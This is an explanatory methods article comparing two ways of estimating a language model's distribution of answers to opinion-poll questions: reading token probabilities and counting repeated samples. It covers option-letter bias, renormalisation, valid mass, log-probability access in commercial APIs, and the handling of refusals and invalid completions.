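# Estimating a language model's opinion distribution from token probabilities or from repeated sampling

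## Survey answers as probability distributions

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models that have been further trained to answer requests. In recent years, researchers have asked these models questions from public opinion polls, on subjects such as guns, religion and trust in science, and compared the models' opinion distributions with those of human respondents. A population's opinion distribution is the share of people who choose each answer option of a question, and a model's is the share of probability that goes to each option.

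Pollsters find the human distribution by counting answers. For a model, researchers commonly either read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers or ask the same question many times and count the answers. Under simple conditions, both procedures estimate the same quantity. Much published work departs from those conditions, and the two procedures can then give different distributions for the same model and question.

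### Why researchers survey language models

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) were concerned that the opinions in a chatbot's replies may affect the many people who read them. For *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, they built OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and compared nine models with the US public and with 60 demographic groups within it. Polls suited the purpose because experts choose the topics and test the wording, thousands of people have already answered, and multiple-choice questions are easy to turn into a prompt, the text that a model receives.

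Other researchers want a substitute for human respondents. They draw answers from a model as a pollster draws them from a population, a practice commonly called silicon sampling (*Tastes without distinction*, 2026). A researcher could, for instance, test a questionnaire on a simulated sample before any person sees it. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who described a respondent's demographic traits in each prompt and reproduced aggregate patterns in US political surveys. Sceptics soon replied that simulated answers can misrepresent how much opinion varies within a population and its subgroups.

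That variation is the reason to compare whole distributions. A tester can check a model's most likely reply to an arithmetic question against the correct answer, but a poll measures how people's answers divide. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, typically put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option. Its top answers tended to match the most common views of liberals and moderates. Comparing only top answers would therefore have made it look highly representative of Democrats, even though Democrats divide on contentious topics. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) also recommend comparing distributions instead of the average responses researchers have often used.

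### From a question to a set of probabilities

OpinionQA contains this question, with its options here in lettered form:

How enthusiastic are you, if at all, about the development of driver-less vehicles?

- A. Very enthusiastic
- B. Somewhat enthusiastic
- C. Not too enthusiastic
- D. Not at all enthusiastic
- E. Refused

The prompt gives the question and the lettered options and ends with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. The first four options run in order from most to least enthusiastic. "Refused" is not on that scale, so Santurkar and colleagues leave it out of the opinion distribution and compare refusals separately.

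A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. After reading the prompt it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $V$ is the vocabulary size. Software usually returns the token's log-probability, $\log p_i$, rather than $p_i$ itself.

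To produce text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the prompt. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the text. The generated text is called a completion. In principle, a fixed prompt always gives the same probabilities at the first position, and the randomness comes from the draw.

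Software often changes the probabilities before drawing a token. It may divide the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, a lower one concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. The software may also truncate the distribution by removing the less likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.

The table shows a four-option example with invented numbers, in which the model puts almost no probability on any token other than the four letters.

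| Option | Share of people | Model's logit | Model's token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 2.77 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| D | 0.10 | −0.92 | 0.02 |

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter, and we can set A's logit to 0. B's logit is 2.77 higher, and because $e^{2.77}$ is about 16, B receives sixteen times A's probability. The model gives B twice its human share and A only a sixth of its human share. Comparing only the top answers would miss these differences, because people and the model have the same top answer.

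### When the two estimates agree

The token-probability estimate takes the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters at the first position after the prompt and usually rescales them to sum to 1. It needs one run of the model per question. In the example, it returns 0.05, 0.80, 0.13 and 0.02.

To estimate the distribution by repeated sampling, a researcher runs the same prompt many times, matches each completion to an answer option, and reports each option's share. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (2026) repeated each request twenty times for every pairing of a question with a demographic group, for a total of 33,600 queries. Sampling takes more computation, but it works on commercial models whose developers do not release probabilities, and it needs no list of answers in advance. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its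 Generalization Properties* (2026) compares a softmax calculation over a list of known answers with 100 sampled words per question. The softmax calculation takes little computation but is "slightly unfair" because it presupposes the list, while sampling comes closer to how a model would guess unaided.

In the simplest case the two procedures must agree. Suppose that every completion is exactly one option token, and that the software draws it at temperature 1 without truncation. Each completion is then an independent draw that lands on option $k$ with probability $p_k$. If $N_k$ of $n$ completions choose option $k$, then

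$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{N_k}{n}\right] = p_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{N_k}{n} \to p_k \text{ as } n \to \infty$$

For any number of completions, the expected share that give a particular answer equals the model's probability for that answer. In the four-option example, batches of 100 completions would average 5 A's, 80 B's, 13 C's and 2 D's. By the law of large numbers, the observed shares approach these probabilities as the number of completions grows. Sampling therefore produces noisy estimates of probabilities that the softmax gives exactly.

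The identity needs five conditions:

1. Every answer is one token. Letters usually are, but names often take several. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), which concerns simulated choices among airports, estimates that a distribution over 300 airport codes would take 300 to 900 runs of the model. One answer may also have several forms: "umbrella" and "Umbrella" are different tokens.
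2. The model writes nothing before the answer. An opening phrase or a stretch of reasoning moves the choice to a later position, where the probabilities depend on the words already written. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, in models trained to follow instructions, first-token probabilities often do not match the answer in the text.
3. All the probability falls on valid options. The total that does so is the valid mass. Santurkar and colleagues report that it was typically at least 30 percent on average, which leaves room for a large remainder.
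4. Both procedures use the same prompt, down to the order and labels of the options.
5. The software samples from the unmodified probabilities, with no change of temperature, no truncation and no greedy decoding.

The two estimates can agree even when the valid mass is low. If the researcher discards every completion that doesn't begin with an option letter, the proportions among the remaining answers still converge to the rescaled token probabilities. The estimates can differ when the researcher also accepts completions such as "I would say B", because the first-token method doesn't assign those to any option.

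The prompt must be identical because small changes to it can have large effects. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found a marked tendency to favour or avoid whichever option was labelled A. With GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, reversing the two answer options for the question about sex could turn an apparent shortage of women into an apparent excess. A researcher who read probabilities from one ordering and sampled from another would be comparing two different distributions.

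Experiments support the identity when the conditions roughly hold. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) told the open model OLMo-2-7B to reply only with a listed option, asked it OpinionQA questions 100 times each, and compared the counts with its log-probabilities. The Wasserstein distance between the two was 0.034. This distance is the minimum amount of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, weighted by the number of steps it moves along the scale. In the four-option example, 100 draws would differ from the true probabilities by about 0.06 on this measure by chance, or by 0.02 after division by the three steps from A to D, so a gap of 0.034 is little evidence of real disagreement. The study applied the developers' recommended temperature to the log-probabilities. Changing the temperature doesn't reduce the agreement as long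 as the log-probabilities and the samples use the same one.

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Models and E-Models*, found similar agreement when they gave eight models a target distribution, such as 0.7 for the number 2 and 0.1 each for 1, 3 and 4, and asked for a list of hundreds of numbers drawn from it. At temperature 1, the average difference per number between the token probabilities, averaged over the whole list, and the shares in the finished list was at most 0.04. But in four of the models, including Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the leading number at each step generally had a probability above 0.9, even when no number in the target distribution had a share above 0.2. The probabilities at a single position would have suggested near certainty, although the finished list was varied. Successive items in one completion are no substitute for fresh completions of the original prompt, because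 each item changes the text on which the next one depends.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* reports an example of modified sampling in which 300 separate requests to Llama-3.3-70B for one destination from Indianapolis, at temperature 0.2, all returned Chicago O'Hare. Such a low temperature strongly favours the leading answer before any answer is drawn, but it may not fully explain the result, since the paper also reports degenerate distributions at its other temperature.

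### What the distribution is for

A researcher may want to know what a deployed model will tell users. That depends on the whole written reply and on the product's settings, including its temperature and any instructions the company adds to the prompt. The researcher can measure this directly by sampling repeatedly under those settings, though only for the kind of question asked. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether results from multiple-choice questions apply to ordinary conversation.

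Shares across many conversations also don't show what happens in each one. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, imagine a model whose answers about the shape of the Earth match the shares in a survey of American adults. In about a tenth of conversations it would assert that the Earth is flat, and the user would see no other view. Wagner and Abend would prefer one reply that describes the range of opinion and the evidence. Sorensen and colleagues see uses for models that match a population's answers, but accept that such randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour needs tight control.

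Researchers may also want to know the model's internal probabilities, for instance to see how further training has shifted them. The token-probability estimate suits this aim because it is exact for one position after one prompt and captures small probabilities that a modest number of samples would miss. Those probabilities may not reflect the world or a population, however. Wagner and Abend give the example of a coin that lands heads more often than tails. The best way to predict a toss is to say "heads" every time, so a model trained to give the best prediction should put nearly all its probability on "heads", however slight the coin's bias.

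The third aim is to simulate a population. Sorensen and colleagues call a model distributionally pluralistic if it is as likely to give each response as the people it is meant to represent. This aim calls for an estimate close to the human distribution, so another possible method is to ask the model to write out a percentage for each option, which produces a verbalized distribution.

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared verbalized distributions with token probabilities on the World Values Survey, instructing three open models to answer as a typical member of a given country. On an alignment score from 0 to 1, the verbalized distributions reached 0.843 to 0.875 and the token probabilities 0.765 to 0.804. The verbalized distributions scored higher because their spread was closer to that of the human answers. The top answers from the two methods were about equally close to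 the top human answers, but they differed from each other on 37 percent of questions, averaged over the models. A model can therefore write percentages that match a population well but give the highest percentage to an option it would not choose under greedy decoding.

Liu and colleagues describe the verbalized distribution as a model's knowledge of a group and the token probabilities as its behaviour. Token probabilities can safely be called behaviour only when the first token determines the written answer.

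The same estimator may not be best for all of these aims, and a more precise estimate for one may not help with another. In the four-option example, the token probabilities put B at exactly 0.80, and thousands of completions under the same conditions would give nearly the same figure. If the model is meant to simulate people of whom 40 percent chose B, its figure is still 40 percentage points too high, however precisely it is measured.

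## Reading the distribution from token probabilities

To read an opinion distribution from token probabilities, a researcher must decide which tokens count as answers and how to treat the probability on the rest. Many studies follow OpinionQA's procedure, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the de facto standard.

### The OpinionQA recipe

Santurkar and colleagues proceed in four steps:

1. They put the question and its lettered options into a prompt that ends with "Answer:", keeping the pollster's order of options.
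2. They run the model once and look up the log-probability of each option letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens.
3. They exponentiate each log-probability, which turns it back into a probability.
4. They divide each probability by the sum over the options, leaving out "Refused".

If $\ell_k$ is the log-probability of option $k$ and $O$ is the set of options without "Refused", the model's opinion distribution is

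$$D(k) = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j \in O} e^{\ell_j}}$$

In the four-option example, the log-probabilities are about −3.00, −0.22, −2.04 and −3.91. Exponentiating them gives 0.05, 0.80, 0.13 and 0.02, which already sum to 1, so normalizing them changes nothing.

Santurkar and colleagues calculate the refusal rate separately, dividing the probability of "Refused" by the total probability of all the answer letters, including the one for "Refused". The two figures should be read together because the opinion distribution excludes refusals. If a model put 0.90 on "Refused", 0.08 on B and 0.02 on C, its opinion distribution would be 80 percent B and 20 percent C, even though nine in ten completions would be refusals.

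The recipe can also use words instead of letters. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) asked 35 models whether they agreed with each of 4,407 statements, such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up", and recorded the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They treated a 0.9 probability of "yes" as a simulated population in which 90 percent agree. They scored each statement by how widely a population agreed on it. The models' scores had a correlation of at most 0.43 with the human scores, which had an internal reliability of 0.60. So a probability from this recipe is not necessarily a good estimate of a population share.

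The log-probabilities have to come from the position where the answer appears. In *How do logprobs work for chat completion API (for GPT-4.1)*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked GPT-4.1 to score a text from 1 to 10 in a structured format. The model wrote 8, but the user's list of token probabilities gave "7" about 15 in a billion and "8" far less. Another user suggested that the list came from the position just before the number, where almost all the probability falls on a space. That user then asked GPT-4o a yes-or-no question, read the probabilities at the answer's position, and got plausible values of 0.679 for "no" and 0.321 for "yes".

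### When an option is missing from the list

Commercial interfaces return log-probabilities for only the most likely tokens. At the time of the OpinionQA study, OpenAI returned at most 100 and AI21 Labs, the other developer in the study, at most 10. When an option's letter is not among the returned tokens, Santurkar and colleagues give it the smaller of two numbers, the probability left over after adding up the returned tokens and the lowest returned probability:

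$$\hat{p}_{\text{missing}} = \min\left(1 - \sum_{t \in R} p_t,\ \min_{t \in R} p_t\right)$$

Here $R$ is the set of returned tokens. The letter's true probability can't exceed either number, because the letter shares the leftover probability with every other unlisted token, and it would have been returned if it were more likely than the last token on the list.

Suppose an interface returns the five most likely tokens: "The" with 0.40, "B" with 0.20, "I" with 0.10, "C" with 0.05 and "A" with 0.02. The remaining tokens share 0.23, but D can have at most 0.02, the lowest returned probability, so D is assigned that value. After renormalising, A has 7 percent, B 69, C 17 and D 7. If D's true probability were close to zero, the correct figures would be about 7, 74, 19 and 0, so using the bound would overstate D's share by about 7 percentage points.

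A longer list tightens the bound on the probability of an unlisted token. With $K$ returned tokens, the bound is at most $1/(K+1)$, which is about 0.17 for five tokens and 0.01 for 100. But even 0.01 is large if the option letters have a total probability of only 0.05.

When several letters are missing, they all receive the same value, and together they may receive more than the leftover probability. If no letter is on the list, every option gets an equal share, so a lack of information looks like an evenly split opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues nearly had this problem because they could see only the top five tokens from OpenAI's models. When they queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, none of the five was an option letter for most questions. They added the instruction "Please respond with a single letter," which put the letters among the top five but may also have changed the distribution.

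### Variants of the estimate

The same option may begin with any of several tokens. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, compared eight ways of obtaining survey answers from ten open models. Their token-based methods add up the probabilities of all tokens that identify the same option, so "Don", "donald" and "Tru" all count towards Donald Trump. The probabilities can be added because a completion begins with only one of these tokens. Adding them makes little difference when the prompt sets a strict format. In the forum example, "Yes" with a capital and "no" with a leading space each had a probability below 0.001 percent. Adding also can't separate options that begin with the same token, such as "Not too enthusiastic" and "Not at all enthusiastic".

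Ahnert and colleagues also restrict the vocabulary, so that the model can produce only tokens from the response options. Other tokens then no longer take up places on the returned list, although a list with fewer places than there are options will still leave some out. Software can do this by masking, which means setting the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. For a set $S$ of valid tokens with logits $z$, the masked probability of token $i$ is

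$$p_i^{\text{mask}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}} = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in S} p_j}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by the unmasked softmax's sum gives the second expression, which is the formula for renormalising. Masking at a given position therefore gives the same distribution as discarding the invalid tokens afterwards and renormalising. The ratio between two options is $e^{z_i - z_j}$ in both cases, so if B is sixteen times as likely as A before masking, it still is afterwards.

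The 2026 revision of *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024) tested the effect of masking in four recent open models, using 48 questions that ask for a choice between two products labelled A and B. In three of the models, masking changed the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities) by less than 0.000001. In Qwen 3.8 27B, the largest change was 0.31, enough to turn an even split into 58 to 42. The likely cause is numerical imprecision in the software, since changing only which other prompts it processed at the same time moved Qwen's log-odds by up to 0.25.

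Masking disallowed tokens and renormalising over the allowed answers give the same distribution when each answer is a single token, but they can differ when answers are longer. Suppose answer A begins with a token of probability 0.5 and continues as required with probability 0.1, while answer B begins with a token of probability 0.1 and continues with certainty. The whole answers then have probabilities 0.05 and 0.10, so renormalising over them gives A one third and B two thirds. Masking at each step gives A five sixths, because only the probabilities of the opening tokens count once the mask forces the continuation. A required output format can introduce a further difference. Mohammadi notes that commercial interfaces pass the format specification to the model as additional tokens, which changes the prompt.

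Some models write a few words before they name an option, so Ahnert and colleagues also tried adding the fixed opening "My answer is" and reading the probabilities after it. The estimate is then conditional on those words. If the model would rarely open a reply that way, the estimate describes its choices in an unusual situation.

Researchers can also do without letters and score the full text of each answer. The log-probability of an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_T$ after a prompt $x$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place:

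$$\log P(a \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1})$$

Long answers tend to score lower than short ones because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Some researchers correct for this with length normalisation, which divides the sum of the log probabilities by $T$, the number of tokens. This can reverse the ranking of the answers. Suppose "Very enthusiastic" is two tokens with probabilities 0.125 and 0.8, and "Not at all enthusiastic" is four with 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9. The products are 0.10 and 0.081, so the shares are 55 and 45 percent. Length normalisation changes the scores to 0.32 and 0.53, and the shares to 37 and 63 percent.

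An answer's unnormalised score is the probability that a completion begins with exactly that text, so repeated sampling can estimate it. The length-normalised score is an average per token, and the frequency of completions does not converge to it. It may still be useful for ranking answers of unequal length, but shares computed from it do not estimate how often the model would give each answer.

When a model scores whole answer texts, the result depends partly on how the answers are worded. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) compares Google's PaLM models with respondents to the World Values Survey by scoring set answer texts, which the thesis calls anchors. It normalises the scores, averages them over several paraphrases of each question, and then corrects for the models' bias towards particular anchors. Earlier versions of the procedure used a single prompt per question and gave unstable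 results.

### What renormalising hides

Renormalising removes all information about the valid mass. In the table, two invented models have the same opinion distribution after renormalising, although one puts 98 percent of its probability on the option letters and the other puts only 2 percent there.

| | A | B | C | D | Valid mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.049 | 0.784 | 0.127 | 0.020 | 0.98 |
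| Second model | 0.0010 | 0.0160 | 0.0026 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| Both, renormalised | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.02 | |

Santurkar and colleagues consider it necessary to check the valid mass to make sure that the distributions are "not just noise". They found it notably high in models trained on human feedback. Their figure of at least 30 percent is an average over questions, so individual questions could still have almost none. In Mohammadi's results on the 48 product questions, Gemma 4 12B had a median valid mass above 0.9999 but a minimum of 0.054, while Muse Glimmer, an open model from Meta, ranged only from 0.774 to 0.971.

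How much a low valid mass matters depends on where the rest of the probability is. If it is on another form of the same letters, such as "B" with a leading space, the researcher can add it in. If it is on "The" or "I", the model would usually have begun a sentence, which might have ended in the same choice or a different one. Mohammadi points out that the renormalised figure can still be interpreted in that case as the probability of each letter given that the reply begins with one of them. For the second model in the table, only one completion in fifty begins with a letter, so the figure is of very little use for learning what the model usually answers. A study should therefore report the valid mass for each question next to the distribution.

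### Which models return log-probabilities

Anyone can compute the probability of every token for an open-weight model, because the developer publishes its parameters. Mohammadi chose such models for this reason, and because a published file stays the same while a company can alter or withdraw a closed model.

Access to token probabilities varies among closed models. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page, support for individual settings differs between models, particularly for newer reasoning models, which generate reasoning text before they answer. Users' tests on the company's forum give more detail but are not official documentation. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, one user confirmed that a request for the log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens worked with GPT-4.1 nano. According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI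 has offered no log-probabilities for reasoning models since o1-preview, and the original GPT-5 doesn't return them either.

Some later models return token log-probabilities, at least in part. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread active in March 2026, users obtained the log-probability of the generated token from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4. Requests for the top five tokens worked with GPT-5.1. With the other three, asking for two or more produced a server error, though a later request for 20 tokens from GPT-5.4 succeeded. *GPT-5.1/5.2* reports getting values only with reasoning switched off, and an empty list whenever the request also enforced a structured output format, which rules out reading probabilities from a reply whose format the interface guarantees.

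In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply confirmed that this interface didn't yet support them, but the exchange doesn't show whether Google's own interface returns them. The OpenAI tests stop at GPT-5.4, and the results changed while the thread was still running. A researcher therefore has to test the exact model, interface and settings, and record the date.

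If an interface returns only the generated token's log-probability, each completion still gives the exact probability of its own answer, provided that the returned value is the model's unmodified one. In the four-option example, a few dozen completions would probably include A, B and C, and so give their exact probabilities, but might not include D.

### Letters and the order of options

Even with a complete list and a valid mass near 1, the probabilities may depend little on what the options mean. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues applied the OpinionQA procedure to 43 models ranging from 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3 and GPT-4. The 25 questions and the human answers, from about 3.2 million people, came from the 2019 American Community Survey, a US census survey.

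To measure how spread out the answers were, they used normalised entropy. For $k$ options with probabilities $p_i$ it is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log p_i$$

Normalized entropy equals 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options are equally likely. In the four-option example, the distribution of people's answers has a normalized entropy of 0.92, and the model's has 0.48.

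Human answers were much more spread out on some questions than on others. People split almost evenly between male and female when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The spread of the base models' answers depended on the model and hardly on the question, and it rose with the logarithm of the model's size.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models were responding to the letters labeling the options. They gave each model every possible order of the options, up to 5,000 orders for long lists and up to 50 for OpenAI's models, while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. With $k$ options, a model that responds only to content would choose A in $1/k$ of cases on average. Every model departed substantially from $1/k$. The departure was largest in models of a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction tuning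 or RLHF did not noticeably reduce it.

In this test A always came first, so a preference for the letter and a preference for the first position would look the same. A further experiment with base models shuffled letters and positions independently. Both mattered, but the letter generally had the stronger effect. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues guessed that "A" benefits from being a common first word of English sentences. When they relabelled option B as "I", which is an even more common first word, small models favoured "I". Less conspicuous letters such as R, S and N somewhat weakened the preference for a letter but strengthened the preference for a position, so choosing neutral labels doesn't solve the problem.

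They adopted a remedy from human survey research, averaging each option's probability over all the orders and calling the result the adjusted response. Suppose the model in the four-option example always gives 0.05, 0.80, 0.13 and 0.02 to the letters A to D, whatever they stand for. Across all orders, each option receives each letter equally often, so each averages 0.25. Removing the letter bias leaves a uniform distribution in this case because the model's answers depended only on the letters.

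After adjustment, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, with normalised entropy near 1 whatever the model's size. The instruction-tuned models varied more between questions, but their answers were still closer to uniform than to those of the US population or any state. GPT-4 came nearest to the human data, though even its answers were closer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

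Near-uniform model probabilities also distort comparisons between groups. Suppose a model gives 0.25 to each of four ordered options, one group answers (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), and another answers (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0). OpinionQA's alignment score divides the Wasserstein distance by the number of steps on the scale, here three, and subtracts the result from 1. The model scores 0.93 with the first group and 0.63 with the second, so it appears to represent the first group far better, even though its answers contain no information about either.

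Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in both the census data and the Pew surveys behind OpinionQA that the more evenly a group's answers were spread, the better the models appeared to represent it. Santurkar and colleagues had reported that base models aligned best with people who were on lower incomes, politically moderate, or Protestant or Catholic, and that all models represented widowed people and those over 65 poorly. In the Pew data, the groups that base models matched best have the most even answers in their demographic categories, and widowed people and those over 65 have the least even. A researcher who explains such rankings by the models' training data first has to rule out the simpler explanation that they reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread.

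Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with reordered options and different prompt templates, and found their results robust. The two findings are compatible because the tendency to match groups whose answers are spread evenly across the options appeared both before and after adjustment. A ranking of groups can therefore stay the same when the options are reordered without reflecting anything specific to the model. Comparisons between models are less robust, because adjustment changed the models' relative order considerably.

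The census questions are an odd test of opinion because they ask for facts about a person the prompt doesn't describe, so an even spread of answers is not unreasonable. Similar results on the Pew surveys and two international opinion surveys address much of this objection, although Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues left OpenAI's models out of those runs because of the cost. Three large chat models (Llama 2 70B Chat and two versions of Llama 3 Instruct) departed from the pattern on the Pew questions before adjustment. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the exact size of the effect may not carry over to current ones.

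Current models still react to details of presentation. Mohammadi asked Gemma 4 12B to choose between a cheap, slow flight and an expensive, fast one. Inserting five blank lines after the question lowered the probability it assigned to the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.593. Mohammadi chose this case because it was striking, so it doesn't show a typical effect. A more systematic test combined ten small edits to wording and format with a change in the first flight's price. The price typically mattered only about as much as the ten edits together for Muse Glimmer, and about four times as much as the edits for Gemma 4 12B.

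Repeated sampling avoids some of these faults. It doesn't rely on a list of top tokens, so it can't miss an option because the list left it out. A low valid mass is also easy to notice, because most completions then don't begin with an option letter. But the completions are drawn from the same distribution that the token probabilities describe, so they have the same biases toward certain letters and positions. Drawing a thousand completions with the options in one order would only estimate that biased distribution more precisely. Mohammadi observes that repeating an unchanged prompt can't reveal these biases, since the distribution changes only when the text does.

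Sampling can correct for the effect of option order without extra runs if the software shuffles the options before each completion. The counts then estimate the model's response distribution averaged over all orders. Calculating that average exactly from token probabilities takes one run per order, or 24 runs for four options and 120 for five, though a random selection of orders gives an approximation.

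## Estimating the distribution by repeated sampling

When an interface doesn't provide log-probabilities, a researcher can estimate the distribution by sampling repeatedly and counting the answers. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, asked models to rate, from 1 to 5, how far they endorsed actions that restrict a right. They computed the distribution over the five ratings from log-probabilities where these were available, and otherwise from 10 completions at temperature 1. With 10 completions, every share is a multiple of 0.1, so a rating with a true probability of 0.02 is estimated as either 0 or at least 0.1. Sampling more completions makes the estimates more precise.

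### From completions to shares

The researcher first fixes everything that affects the distribution: the model version, the prompt, the temperature, any truncation and the maximum length of a reply. The software then generates $n$ completions, each from a fresh copy of the prompt so that no answer can influence another. Each completion needs its own random seed, the number that starts the software's random number generator. If every request uses the same seed, the software may return the same completion $n$ times, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model always gives that answer.

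Next, the researcher assigns each completion to an option. A short program can do this for replies such as "B" or "B. Somewhat enthusiastic", but longer replies have to be interpreted, often by a second language model. In *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), models gave free-text interview answers without seeing the options, and a language model then matched each answer to an option. Its labels agreed with an expert's at a Cohen's kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People also disagree about such replies. Two annotators who rated 100 open-ended answers for Samway and colleagues chose the same point on the five-point scale for 56 of them and were within one point of each other on 95.

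Drawing more completions doesn't remove labelling errors. If the labelling model marks one in ten B answers as C, B's share in the four-option example would approach 0.72 instead of 0.80, and C's would approach 0.21 instead of 0.13.

The last step is to count. If $c(y_i)$ is the option assigned to completion $y_i$, the estimate for option $k$ is

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{N_k}{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[c(y_i) = k]$$

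where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lee, An and Thorne (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Capture Dissenting Human Voices?*, call this Monte Carlo Estimation and call the token-probability method Log Probability Estimation.

### Refusals and unreadable answers

Some completions fit no option. The model may decline to give an opinion, name two options, or reach the length limit before it answers. If $N_0$ is the number of such completions, the researcher can keep them as a separate category and divide every count by $n$, or drop them and divide the other counts by $n - N_0$. The table shows both calculations for 100 invented completions.

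| | A | B | C | D | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 4 | 64 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Share when invalid answers stay in | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Share when invalid answers drop out | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.025 | |

Dropping the invalid answers raises B's share by 16 percentage points. It also reduces the sample from 100 completions to 80, so the estimated shares are a little less precise.

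The shares among valid answers describe the model's answers when it chooses an option. They describe its overall leanings only if the invalid completions would have divided in the same way, and there is often no evidence that they would. If all 20 invalid completions had leaned towards B, its share would be 0.84, and if none had, it would be 0.64. Refusals may also depend on the answer. Suppose a model would choose D in 10 percent of completions but refuses in half of those cases. Dropping the refusals gives D a share of about 5 percent, and the distribution doesn't show that half of D's answers are missing.

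A study of what users will read should include refusals in its results, because users read those too. A study that compares the model with survey respondents who all chose an option can reasonably drop refusals, as long as it reports how many there were. Either study should count refusals separately from unreadable answers, since a refusal is a response to the question, while a reply cut off by the length limit is a fault in the set-up.

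Some researchers resend the prompt until they get a valid answer. This gives the same expected shares as dropping invalid answers, but the number of invalid answers is lost unless the software logs them. In *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data*, Robinson (2026) instead rejects invalid or truncated requests without repairing or regenerating them, and flags any experimental condition in which fewer than 99 percent of requests are valid. Some of these requests asked for ten simulated people at once, so one invalid answer removed all ten.

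### Several answers in one completion

Asking for many answers in a single completion saves money. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes having the model write 30 answers as a string of digits. As with the lists of numbers in Gu and colleagues' experiment, these answers are not independent draws. They would be equivalent to 30 separate completions of the original prompt only if neither the earlier answers nor the request for a list changed the probabilities.

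Dependence changes how much information the list contains. If any two answers in a list of $m$ have a correlation of $\rho$ in whether they choose a given option, which each answer does with probability $p$, the variance of that option's share is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{m}\left[1 + (m-1)\rho\right]$$

With 30 answers and a correlation of 0.2, the bracket equals 6.8, so the list gives about as much information as four independent answers. The correlation can also be negative, when a model balances its list as it writes. The shares then vary less than those of independent draws, but they reflect what the model treats as a suitable mix. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, an open reasoning model. When asked for random samples, the model calculated how often each outcome should appear, then wrote that it had no way to shuffle the list.

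Models also made cruder errors when asked to list 1,024 random values in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026). They often returned the wrong number of values, and some lists repeated every ten values. Across many lists, the values in the first two positions did not follow the requested distribution.

Still, lists often match a requested distribution better than separate completions. Across the models in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the Wasserstein distance from a uniform distribution was about 0.01 for lists and 0.15 for separate completions. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (2026) found the same trade-off in Llama-3.1-8B: separate completions had a large error, while the values within a list depended heavily on one another. In these tasks, unlike in opinion questions, the prompt states the target distribution, so a model writing a list can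 compensate for what it has already written.

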